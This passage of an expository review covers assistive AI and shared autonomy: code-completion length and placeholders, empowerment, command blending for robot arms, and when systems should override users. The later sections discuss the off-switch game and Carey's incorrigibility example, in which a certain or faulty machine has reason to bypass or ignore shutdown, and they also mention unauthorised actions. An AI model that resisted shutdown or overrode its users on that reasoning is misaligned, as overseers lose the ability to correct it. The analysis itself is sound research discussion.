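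Acceptance is a poor guide to how long a suggestion should be. A programmer is more likely to accept a correct first line than a whole function with one mistake, so a system that maximised acceptance could end up offering very little. Researchers trained a model to predict acceptance and used it to score every possible opening fragment of the correct solutions to 164 problems. When the model was given at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring fragment fell within the first fifth of the remaining code in over 60 problems. In at least 40, it was a single token (a word, symbol or part of a word). The model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, so some of the bias towards short fragments may reflect the length of those suggestions.

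### Leaving blanks

An assistant can also suggest the whole passage but leave out the doubtful parts. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3 million real interactions with a code-completion system. In 61% of cases, programmers either accepted the suggestion and then edited it, or rejected it and then wrote code more than 80% similar to it. Programmers may have made some of those edits because they changed their minds, but the figure suggests that the system often got most of the code right and a few details wrong.

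Adaptive placeholder completion puts a blank where the model is uncertain, and the programmer jumps to it with the Tab key. For example, the code around a shop's pricing function may show that the best customers get a discount but not how large it is. An ordinary system might write 0.8, which the programmer would have to notice and correct. Adaptive placeholder completion writes the rest of the line and leaves the number blank.

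To decide when a blank is better, let C_PC be the cost of filling one and C_HC the cost of correcting a wrong guess (the letters stand for placeholder completion and hard completion). If the model's most likely token has probability P, guessing costs C_HC × (1 − P) on average, because a right guess costs nothing. A blank always costs C_PC. The blank is cheaper when:

P < 1 − C_PC / C_HC

If filling a blank takes the user 1 unit of effort and correcting an error takes 4, guessing saves effort on average when the assistant's confidence is above a threshold of 0.75. At a confidence of 0.6, guessing takes 1.6 units on average, compared with 1 for leaving a blank. At 0.9, guessing takes 0.4. Horvitz's formula gives the same threshold, since a wrong guess takes 3 more units than a blank and a right one saves 1.

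Applying a fixed threshold to ordinary models brought no net benefit, because badly placed blanks cancelled out the useful ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to editing effort that varies from one piece of code to another. They therefore trained models to place blanks without a fixed threshold. To make training examples, they compared earlier suggestions with users' final code and replaced the mismatches with blanks. They then trained the models further, rewarding completions that needed less editing.

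On 523 examples where annotators had judged a blank necessary, training the models reduced the estimated editing effort by 19% to 50%. The blanks may account for only a small part of that reduction. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the estimate fell from 60.75 to 36.38. A version trained on users' final code without any blanks reached 39.29, so ordinary training could have achieved nearly nine-tenths of the reduction.

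The evidence from real use is stronger. In a trial covering 1.8 million interactions, programmers spent 2.3 seconds reading and editing each completion with the new system, which leaves blanks, compared with 3.3 seconds without blanks. They also moved the cursor 37% less, even though the completions were slightly longer.

From these results, the researchers estimate that C_PC is between 0.62 and 0.68 times C_HC, which would put the threshold between about 0.3 and 0.4. But the figures are averages for whole completions under each system, including parts where nobody filled a blank or corrected an error, so they don't isolate the two costs in the formula.

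### Why high entropy doesn't always call for a blank

Zhu and colleagues also restate their rule in terms of entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Their theorem puts the threshold at:

H* = ln(C_HC / (C_HC − C_PC))

With penalties of 1 and 4, the entropy threshold is ln(4/3), or about 0.29 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). Above that threshold, according to the theorem, a blank always has a lower average penalty than a guess.

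The proof assumes that all the candidate tokens are equally likely. Suppose instead that one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 1,000 share the remaining 0.1 equally. The entropy is:

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.0001 ≈ 0.09 + 0.92 ≈ 1.02 nats

The entropy is more than three times the threshold, but guessing still has a lower loss (0.4) than leaving a blank (1). The many unlikely alternatives raise the entropy without making the best guess much less reliable.

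The researchers acknowledge that real probabilities are far from equal and describe their assumption as a worst case. It is the worst case for guessing because, for any given entropy, the top token's probability is lowest when all candidates are equally likely. The opposite conclusion is therefore safe. If the entropy is below 0.29, the top token's probability must be above 0.75, so the system should guess. If the entropy is higher, the system has to check the top token's probability. The counterexample doesn't affect the rule based on confidence, which never assumed equal probabilities.

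### Helping without guessing the goal

Some researchers have tried to avoid inferring the goal at all. An assistant can instead increase the user's empowerment, which measures how much their actions can influence what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions A and the resulting state S:

empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before the person's actions are known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach, so a second route to the same state doesn't increase it. Someone who can reach only one state has an empowerment of 0 bits, and someone who can reach four has 2 bits.

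*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", used this idea to help people without inferring their goals. In one simulation, heavy blocks trapped a person in the centre of a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that inferred the goal from a short list containing the true goal always succeeded, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. The success rate fell to 55% when the list left out the true goal, and to 50% when it included every square. An assistant that maximised empowerment always succeeded, though the person needed 4.8 steps.

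The goal-inferring assistant failed when it put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence. To increase the person's empowerment, the assistant would have had to move the block away.

Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with help from an assistant that didn't know the landing site. Computing empowerment was too slow for live use, so they instead rewarded the assistant for keeping the craft in states from which random movements led to widely different positions. This steadied the craft, and people landed successfully 33% of the time, compared with 17% when the assistant trained without the extra reward. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant tended to override the pilot and hover. Landing reduces the number of places the craft can go next, so an assistant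 that only keeps options open may prevent the user from landing.

### Stopping where the user has a choice

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to code completion. If the next piece of code is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the program, so the assistant might as well supply it. The assistant should stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

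The Empower method cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each following token. It multiplies these probabilities and keeps the longest continuation whose product stays above a threshold. The assistant then trains on many such examples, so it learns where to stop without doing the calculation itself.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5, and the threshold is 0.9. The combined probability is 0.99 after one token, about 0.97 after two and 0.92 after three. The fourth would reduce it to 0.46, so the training example ends after the third. The method can also stop where the next token is nearly certain. If every token had a probability of 0.99, the example would end after ten, because an eleventh would bring the product below 0.9.

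The entropy of the programmer's next token is also only an upper limit on empowerment, the token's influence over the rest of the program. A predictable token therefore has little influence, but an unpredictable one may have little too. For example, a programmer might be equally likely to name a variable "total" or "result" without caring which.

Eighteen people each worked on one of two short Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was a model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

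Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would rather use the Empower assistant. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and participants accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%). They later deleted 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 12.9. Its suggestions were about half as long, so there was less to delete. Participants did not find either assistant's suggestions significantly more relevant, and Ellis and colleagues do not report whether anyone solved the problem faster.

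It is also unclear how much the participants valued stopping at the next choice. The researchers used a pilot study to pick a threshold of 1/16, which lets a training example continue through three even choices in a row, since their combined probability is 1/8. The participants may simply have liked shorter and less frequent suggestions.

The simulations used a stricter threshold of about 0.8, with a language model playing the programmer on 554 competition problems. With Google's Gemma 3 27B in that role, an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B helped solve 17.6% of the problems after Empower training. The best version trained on a fixed number of tokens reached 7.0%, and the untrained model 6.4%. The advantage was smaller with Llama 3.3 70B as the programmer and Qwen3 8B as the assistant. Empower reached 21.8% and the untrained model limited to ten tokens reached 19.8%, a difference within the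 margin of error. The study doesn't include results for the simulated programmer working alone, so it is unclear how much any of the assistants helped.

In these simulations, the programmer often accepted more suggestions from the assistant limited to ten tokens but solved fewer problems with it. This supports Mozannar and colleagues' warning about acceptance rates.

### Overconfident, unwanted and unauthorised completions

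All three approaches depend on probabilities that may be wrong, and these errors matter most when the stakes are high. Suppose a right act gains 1 and a wrong one loses 99, so a system should act only if it is more than 99% confident. A system that is 99.5% confident would act, but if it is really right only 90% of the time, it loses 9 per act on average. If a wrong act lost only 1, the same overconfidence would do no harm, because 90% is well above the new threshold of 50%. High thresholds are also hard to check. A run of 300 correct actions would only just give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

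Zhu and colleagues note that code models often invent details with high certainty. Training a model to leave blanks doesn't eliminate this. On their examples that required a blank, the fully trained models left one only 44% to 68% of the time and guessed otherwise.

Even an accurate prediction of what programmers usually write can be unhelpful, because the programmer using the assistant may want something else. The most likely continuation may also be a common mistake. Ellis and colleagues trained on solutions written by a language model and didn't remove the ones that failed their tests, and an assistant trained this way can learn to complete code with predictable errors.

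An action can be predictable without being permitted. Most programmers who save a change in Git will later send it to the shared server, so an assistant could predict that step with high confidence. If only one person on the team may do so, the assistant could be just as confident, but sending the change for anyone else would be unauthorised. This matters little while the assistant only makes suggestions, but Ellis and colleagues propose extending their method to agents that take predictable actions automatically.

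Horvitz's rule can allow for this if the designer assigns a low utility to unauthorised actions, but the system must then be able to identify those actions. His utilities also measure what is good for the user, so they reflect a colleague's loss of a branch only if someone has included it.

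## Blending the user's command with the machine's

A moving robot arm can mix the user's command with its own and carry out the mixture, many times a second, whereas an assistant that deletes branches has to either act or wait. Arbitration is the rule that sets the weight of each command. Its most common form is linear blending, a weighted average of the two. The weights can be fixed, but the 2025 review by Farhadi and colleagues also describes systems that adjust them according to confidence in the user's intention or distance from an obstacle.

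### A robotic arm moved by brain signals

*Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (Downey, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) tested linear blending with two people with tetraplegia, or paralysis of all four limbs. Implanted electrodes recorded their brain activity, and a decoder turned it into four velocities for a robotic arm, three for moving the hand through space and one for opening or closing it. One participant, a 54-year-old woman, had earlier controlled up to ten dimensions of movement, but 31 months after her implant surgery her signals supported only four. The other, a 28-year-old man, had electrodes in sensory and parietal areas instead of the motor cortex, which probably made his control less reliable.

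A camera tracked the objects on the table, and the system stored hand positions from which the robot could grasp each one securely. A cone-shaped region 25 cm long extended from each position, widening away from the object. Outside the cone, the user had full control of the arm's movement. Once the hand entered it, the system assumed that the user wanted to grasp that object and began to blend:

C = (1 − α)R + αB

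C is the velocity sent to the arm, R is the robot's command, B is the command decoded from the brain, and α is the user's share of control. (Many later papers use α for the machine's share.) The user's share depends on how close the hand is:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−aD + o))

D is the distance to the grasping position, scaled from 0 at the position itself to 1 at the far end of the cone. The constant a sets how abruptly control shifts, and o helps set the distance at which it shifts. Downey and colleagues chose a = 11.6 and o = 6.9. With these values, the user's share of control is about 0.99 at D = 1, 0.25 at D = 0.5 and 0.001 at D = 0. Control is evenly split at D = 0.59, or roughly 15 cm from the grasping position.

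A user who didn't want the object could steer the hand out of the cone and regain full control. A video shows the man doing this after the system picked the wrong object. But the formula makes escaping much easier early in the approach. To cancel the robot's forward command, a command to go straight back must be three times as fast at D = 0.5 and about 55 times as fast at D = 0.25.

During the approach, the system kept the hand open and ignored commands to open or close it, so that a stray signal couldn't close it too soon. At the grasping position, the hand closed only when the user commanded it. The user then regained control of the arm's movement, while a filter suppressed brief release commands so that the object wouldn't drop.

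The participants had two minutes to move a cube from the table onto a box, and the researchers didn't tell them whether the assistance was on. The woman succeeded in 78% of her 36 trials with assistance and 22% of 36 without it. The man succeeded in 46% of 24 trials with assistance and none of 24 without it. Both rated the task's difficulty at just over 4 out of 10 with assistance and about 8 without it. Assistance helped most before the grasp. In the woman's successful trials, the hand typically travelled 0.70 m before the first attempt to grasp, compared with 2.04 m without assistance, while the distance after the grasp hardly changed.

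With only one cube on the table, the system could hardly choose the wrong object, so the man also tried a task with two cubes 10 cm apart. The researchers told him which cube to lift but did not tell the system. He succeeded in 92% of 24 trials with assistance and 46% of 24 trials without it. He lifted the wrong cube in only one assisted trial, so the assistance seldom overrode his choice, though this evidence comes from one person and one spacing.

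This system inferred the user's intention from nearness to the object. It treated entering the cone as wanting to grasp the object, so a user who wanted to push it had no way to express that. Downey and colleagues suggest adding a switch so the user could turn the assistance off.

### When the average is worse than either command

In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) objects to linear blending in general because the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. Suppose a powered wheelchair is heading for a post. The user steers 45 degrees to the left, and the machine steers 45 degrees to the right at the same speed. Either command would avoid the post, but an equal blend drives the wheelchair straight into it.

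Trautman proves that linear blending is a special case of a broader method, which looks for the most probable movement given both the user's input and the machine's model of its surroundings. The special case takes the user's command literally and represents the machine's plan as a single bell curve around one preferred movement. The weights then follow from two numbers:

user's share = σ / (σ + γ)

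Here σ is the variance of the machine's bell curve, or how far the machine can depart from its preferred movement, and γ is how far the result can depart from the user's command. If σ is 3 and γ is 1, the user's share is 0.75.

A single bell curve suits a hand approaching a cube, since a movement between the user's and the robot's usually still brings the hand closer. It doesn't suit steering around the post, where the machine's good movements form two peaks, left and right, and a movement between them would hit the post. A machine that modeled both peaks could switch to the left-hand path when the user steered left.

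### Learning how much to help

One way to avoid bad averages is to carry out either the user's action or the machine's, never a mixture. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), McMahan, Peng and colleagues built a copilot that replaces the user's action only when its own would be better for every possible goal. If a user pushes towards the pill bottle, the copilot can't redirect the arm to the mug, because that would be worse for someone who wants the bottle. But it could replace a push that would drive the gripper into the table. They prove that this rule does not make a near-perfect user worse, and that with a very poor user it performs at least as well as the copilot. The rule depends on good estimates of each action's value, which they took from an AI agent trained to do the task.

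*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) presents BRACE, which returns to linear blending but learns the weights. BRACE computes the probability of each goal from the direction and speed of the user's input, using Bayes' rule and the noisily rational model. A neural network then uses all of these probabilities and the distance to obstacles to set the machine's share of the blended command.

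BRACE's main change is to train the inference and the arbitration together. When the inference was trained separately, its probabilities could be accurate on average, yet the system sometimes reduced its help in narrow passages, where the user needed more, or helped too forcefully before the goal was clear. In joint training, the result of each movement adjusts the goal probabilities as well as the weights. This makes the probabilities more useful for deciding how much to help, but could make them less accurate as estimates of what the user wants.

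Twelve people used a game controller to steer a cursor past obstacles to a target. The study compared BRACE with IDA, with an older method (DQN) that learns to assist by trial and error without an explicit model of goals, and with a version in which users set the machine's share of control themselves.

| Condition | Success | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
| User sets the machine's share | 86.8% | 4.50 s |
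| DQN | 89.8% | 5.62 s |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

In BRACE, the machine's share of the command averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement, when the goal was least clear, and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer.

In a separate comparison, a version whose inference stayed fixed after its initial training succeeded 81.5% of the time and took 4.13 seconds. Joint training raised success to as much as 94.9% and cut the time to 3.08 seconds. A version that received no information about the goal took 3.96 seconds, slightly less than the fixed version. If the conditions were the same, separately trained goal probabilities were no better than none. That supports joint training, but it also makes the fixed version a weak baseline.

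Farhadi and colleagues also tested BRACE on a simulated robot arm that had to put a cube in one of three similar bins. BRACE succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 74% for DQN and 68% for IDA. The users were simulated too, so the evidence from real people comes only from the cursor task.

They also prove that the machine's best share of the blend falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as obstacles leave less room. The result about obstacles follows almost directly from the assumption that help becomes more valuable when space is tight. The proof also assumes that performance changes smoothly around a best blend, so it doesn't solve the problem of the post, where the user's path and the machine's are both safe but a blend of them isn't.

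### Blending with a pretrained robot policy

BRACE needs a list of goals and an expert controller for the task. *SAPS* (Shared Autonomy for Policy Steering; Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead blends the user's joystick commands with the output of a vision-language-action model, a general-purpose robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy follows the written instruction, and the user pushes the joystick when the policy goes wrong. SAPS doesn't estimate what the user intends.

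Zhou and colleagues compared three arbitration rules. Under "takeover", the user has full control whenever they move the joystick. Under "blending", the user and the policy have equal shares. The "cosine" rule depends on the angle θ between their commands:

machine's share = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

The machine's share is 0.998 when the two commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and 0.002 when they are opposite. A user can therefore take control by steering against the policy, whereas in Downey and colleagues' system the user's share depended only on the hand's position. The user also has priority over the gripper. On the real robot, once the user opens or closes it, the policy can't reverse that action for five seconds.

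Fourteen able-bodied people tried the system in simulation, with tasks such as putting cups on plates, and thirteen of them also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. These are their success rates:

| Condition | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Joystick alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Cosine | 75.0% | 67.2% |
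| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

With SAPS, people used the joystick less than half the time on average. All three rules significantly improved success over the joystick alone on the real arm, but only the cosine rule did in simulation. Equal blending probably failed there because one task required a long movement opposite to the policy's. With equal weights, two opposite commands of the same strength cancel out and the arm doesn't move.

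Farhadi and colleagues recommend continuous blending over switching, but takeover, a switching method, had the highest success rate on the real arm. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because IDA replaces the user's action automatically, whereas in takeover the user decides when to switch. BRACE's advantage over IDA may therefore be weak evidence about how blending compares with switching that the user controls.

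Skilled operators had less to gain in accuracy. On ten simulated tasks, expert users succeeded 98.8% of the time with the joystick alone and between 92.6% and 97.4% of the time with the SAPS rules. But successful trials took 11 to 13 seconds with SAPS, compared with 46 with the joystick alone, and SAPS needed input on at most 30% of steps. An experienced operator with quadriplegia also worked faster with SAPS but preferred the joystick alone.

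SAPS has no model of the user's intention, so it can't detect when the policy is confidently pursuing the wrong goal. When the user releases the joystick, the policy regains full control and may resume the mistake. The cosine rule can also fail when the user and the policy steer around opposite sides of an obstacle. If each command points 45 degrees to its side, the two are at right angles and receive equal weight. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that blending can then steer the arm into the obstacle, but they note that the user can back out by pushing directly against the policy.

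### Correcting a command without averaging

A diffusion model can turn a user's command into a more expert one without averaging it with a second command. Such a model learns to produce realistic examples by removing random noise in small steps. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, trained one on expert actions. At each moment, their copilot partly covers the user's action with noise:

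noised action = √ā × user's action + √(1 − ā) × random noise

The model then removes the noise, which moves the action towards those in the expert demonstrations. The forward diffusion ratio controls the amount of noise. At a ratio of 0, the user's action passes through unchanged. As the ratio rises, ā falls and less of the user's action remains. In one simulation, the user always wanted the goal on the left, but the demonstrations also included a goal on the right. Moderate noise helped the user reach the left-hand goal more often. With the ratio near 1, the copilot ignored the user's input and went to each goal about equally often.

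Seventeen people landed a simulated spacecraft at a particular site 2% of the time without the copilot and 32% of the time with it. But simulated pilots that didn't know the site landed there 25% to 27% of the time with the same kind of copilot. Much of the improvement may come from the copilot's ability to land safely rather than from its following each person's choice of site. In a test with a real robotic arm, people placed a disk on one of two posts 89% of the time without the copilot and every time with it.

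A diffusion copilot can also make a skilled user perform worse. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated an expert threading a nut onto a bolt. The expert's average progress score fell from 0.61 alone to 0.28 with a diffusion copilot, even though the copilot had learned from expert demonstrations.

Their own system, Residual Copilot, keeps the user's whole command and adds a learned correction of limited size:

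action = user's command + scale × correction

The simulated expert scored 0.74 with this copilot. Sha and colleagues trained the copilot in simulation with a stand-in for the user, which replayed short segments from less than five minutes of recorded human control. Twelve novices then used it on a real robot arm to fit gears and pegs, and four experienced operators used it to thread nuts. It raised their success rates and generally reduced completion times. When people picked up a peg, the copilot steadied the gripper above it and let them decide when to grasp, much as Downey and colleagues' system did. But each copilot learned from rewards for completing a particular task, so it did not need to work out which task the user intended.

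Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, combine a general-purpose robot policy with an approach close to the one Trautman proposed. They treat the user's command as a noisy measurement of the intended action:

P(action | command) ∝ P(command | action) × P(action)

The policy supplies the prior, P(action), which can have several peaks. Like a diffusion model, the policy builds each movement from noise in small steps, and Assistron uses the command to steer every step. The arm follows the command more closely when the assumed error in the command is smaller. In a test with a drawer and a toy grape, this method produced significantly shorter paths than linear blending, which worked poorly when the policy's movements conflicted with the user's.

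Assistron also reverses the division of labour in Downey and colleagues' 2016 system. Its policy moves the arm towards an object by itself, then Assistron prompts the user to take over the grasp or release, because such policies tend to fail at the moment of contact. In the 2016 system, the brain signals were imprecise, but the robot had the exact position for its hand. The machine's share of control should therefore depend on whether the user or the machine is better at each stage, not just on how close the hand is to an object.

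Seventeen able-bodied people used Assistron to rearrange a table, a five-part task. They completed 91.3% of the parts on average, compared with 96.3% using only the joystick and 13.7% when the policy acted on spoken instructions alone. Assistron was no faster than the joystick, but people had to steer or speak only 56.5% of the time and reported less mental and physical effort. However, they trusted it less than the joystick.

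As with the pill bottle, the prior hinders a user who wants something unusual, here a movement the policy would almost never make. Song and colleagues suggest detecting commands for such movements and returning full control to the joystick.

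## When the system overrides a command

A system overrides its user when it does something other than what the user commanded or intended. It may correct a slip in execution, as when an assistive arm straightens a shaky push towards a pill bottle. It may substitute another goal, as when the arm fetches a mug although the user wanted the bottle. Or it may block a harmful act, as when the arm withholds the bottle because the user has already taken today's dose.

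The same argument can support all of these cases. People sometimes give commands that don't serve what they want. A system can often infer what they want from their behaviour and the situation. So a system that acts on its inference will serve them better than one that obeys.

Anyone who has used a joystick with an unsteady hand would accept the first premise. The second depends on the system's model of the user, which may be wrong. The conclusion also requires that, when the command and the inference disagree, the inference is right more often or its mistakes do less harm.

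### A proof that disobedience can pay

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, turn this argument into a theorem. On each turn, a human orders an action, and a robot either carries it out or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and safety. Only the human knows the weights, but the robot can learn about them from the orders. Two quantities describe the robot:

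obedience = P(the robot does what the human ordered)

autonomy advantage = average of (value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action)

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero. A robot that chooses the best action given everything it has inferred has an advantage of zero or more on every turn, because it can always choose to follow the order. Milli and colleagues also prove that always obeying is the best policy only if the human never makes a mistake.

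The weights stay the same from turn to turn, so the robot eventually learns them and obeys only the orders that are best for the human. People who make more mistakes gain more in the end, but they wait longer because their orders are less informative. Fixed weights suit lasting preferences, such as how fast a wheelchair should go. An intended action can change from one minute to the next, so earlier commands show only what the user usually wants.

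Suppose an assistive arm has one button for the mug and one for the pill bottle, and its user presses the wrong button 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 presses, 950 are meant for the mug and 50 for the bottle. An arm that always obeys fetches the right item 900 times. The user presses the bottle button 140 times, 45 times because they want the bottle and 95 times by mistake. An arm that uses these figures treats each of those 140 presses as a probable mistake, so it always fetches the mug and is right 950 times.

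The arm that always fetches the mug fails all 50 times the user wants their pills. The obedient arm would bring them 45 of those times. Overriding the bottle button therefore prevents 95 mistakes and causes 45 others, so it is worthwhile only if going without the pills is less than about 2.1 times as bad as going without the mug. If the user pressed the wrong button only 4% of the time, the obedient arm would be right 960 times, while the other arm would still be right 950 times.

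Milli and colleagues' robot can only obey or disobey, but a real robot arm could also ask. If the arm asked which object the user wanted after each of the 140 presses of the bottle button, and the user answered correctly, it would be right 995 times. The theorem shows that overriding can be better than obeying, but it doesn't show that overriding is better than asking.

The result that a robot should always obey a perfectly rational person also assumes that the person can order any action. Someone who can only act alongside the robot may have no clear way to tell it what they want, as in the example of the tall and squat shapes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this problem arises whenever every best move for one goal is also a best move for another. If k moves are best for the first goal and m for the second, a single move by a perfectly rational person can multiply the odds of the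 first goal by at most m/k. If the two goals have the same best moves, the odds don't change.

### When the model leaves something out

The advantage is guaranteed to be non-negative only if the robot's model is correct. In the pill example, an arm that treated all wrong fetches as equally bad would override the bottle button even if missing the pills were ten times as bad as missing the mug. Its estimate of what the user wanted would be accurate, but its model would leave out how much the pills mattered.

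Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that chose among ten actions using an incorrect model of what a human cared about. When the model lacked features that mattered to the human, the robot obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

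A robot can disobey a user because its model of the user's preferences is missing a feature. Suppose a robot runs a bath that can be cold, warm or hot, and its model includes only a preference for more heat or less. Under that model, the best choice is always hot or cold, so the robot treats every order for a warm bath as a mistake. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that acts on inferred preferences will never follow an order that none of the preferences in its model can explain.

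They also found that the theoretically optimal robot can go wrong if it misjudges how often the human errs. A robot that uses maximum likelihood doesn't have this problem. It ignores the prior and picks the preferences that make the human's orders most probable. It also follows the human's first order whenever any robot that infers preferences from orders would. In the pill example, a maximum-likelihood arm would treat each press as a first order and always obey. It would be right 900 times instead of 950, but the user would nearly always get the pills when they wanted them.

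This tendency to obey first orders can be used to test the robot's model. The robot obeys for an initial period and checks whether its model could have explained each order if that order had come first. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when its model was missing features, and equally well when it wasn't.

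### Why an uncertain machine would defer

Similar reasoning can give a machine a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot with a plan whose value to a human is uncertain. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell the human about the plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose a coding agent wants to delete some branches. It believes there is an 80% chance that deleting them is worth 10 to the programmer and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the programmer always permits good deletions and stops bad ones, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The agent does better by leaving the decision to the programmer, even though it thinks the deletion is probably a good idea. Waiting carries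 no penalty in this game, unlike asking the questions that Dong and colleagues studied.

Suppose the programmer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the deletion is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12e, which is more than the 4 from acting at once only if e is below 1/3. If the agent is 98% sure that the deletion is good, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so the agent has a reason to wait only if the programmer errs less than about 4% of the time. An agent that was completely certain would have a reason to bypass anyone who might stop it by mistake.

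Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about the plan's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × r − |μ| × P(correction)

Here r measures how much more likely the human is to permit a plan as its value rises, and P(correction) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and when the human's decisions track the plan's value. It has less reason to wait when its best guess is strongly for or against the plan and the human is likely to overrule it.

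Their example of a human who shouldn't have the final say is a toddler alone in a self-driving car. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's problem is a limited ability to reason. But the formula doesn't make that distinction. If a tremor makes someone hit the stop button by accident, the presses carry less information and the robot has less reason to stop. A button that is harder to press by accident would be a better remedy than a robot that ignores the button.

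Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows nothing about what people want is no use to them. In the analysis, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

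### Carey's reply

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that people need an off switch most when the machine has been built wrongly, and that this is when the incentive to respect it can disappear. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a form of assistance game.)

In his example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 to half of users and −50 to the other half. But one machine in ten has a sign error in its code, so it computes 54 where the true value is −50. A faulty machine therefore chooses the risky action for every user. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since nobody can gain more than 2, the average is negative whatever instructions people give.

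An off switch doesn't help if the machine can choose whether to obey it. The faulty machine is uncertain about which kind of user it has, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, but it expects to do well by continuing whichever it has. A shutdown command can only provide evidence about the kind of user, so it doesn't change the machine's choice.

A switch that the machine cannot refuse helps. The user asks for the safe action and then orders a shutdown. Working machines deliver 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine will avoid the switch if it can find a way to. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working machine shut itself down unnecessarily. Compensating the machine for the reward it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the switch carries a small penalty, but fails if avoiding it brings a small gain.

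Carey also finds a gap in Milli and colleagues' test for a faulty model. Suppose a machine can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. When the human repeatedly chooses the good action, the machine's predictions all appear correct, but it then takes the bad one. If the good action were shutting down, the machine could pass the test and still ignore every order to stop.

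Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem still holds despite this criticism, because it applies to cases where the machine's model is right. Carey proposes putting the shutdown command in a small, separate module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. For an assistive arm, that would mean a stop button that cuts power to the motors. A button that only gives the arm more evidence about its user's wishes would offer much less protection.

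### Faster, with less effort, but not always preferred

Success in these models depends only on the value of the outcome, so they don't account for users who dislike losing control. Experiments with people can show how much that dislike matters.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that what people consider a good division of control between themselves and a robot depends on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on the individual. According to Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, the trends in that experiment suggest that people's preference for aggressive or timid assistance varied with how accurately the robot predicted their goal and how complex the task seemed. Aggressive assistance is more useful when the robot predicts the goal correctly, but users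 find it harder to correct when the prediction is wrong.

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) compared that style of blending with a robot that helps before it knows the goal. The blending system predicted a single goal and helped only when the hand was close to a target. Their system chooses movements that reduce the expected remaining work across all possible goals, weighted by their probabilities. If a canteen, a block and a cup all stand in front of the arm, it moves forward without waiting to learn which one the user wants. It is penalized for departing far from the user's command.

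Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up each object once with each system. They were significantly faster and gave significantly less input with the new system, but they tended to prefer blending. They rated their willingness to use blending at 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the new system. On a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for the new system, their average preference was 2.9. With so few people, neither preference result was statistically significant.

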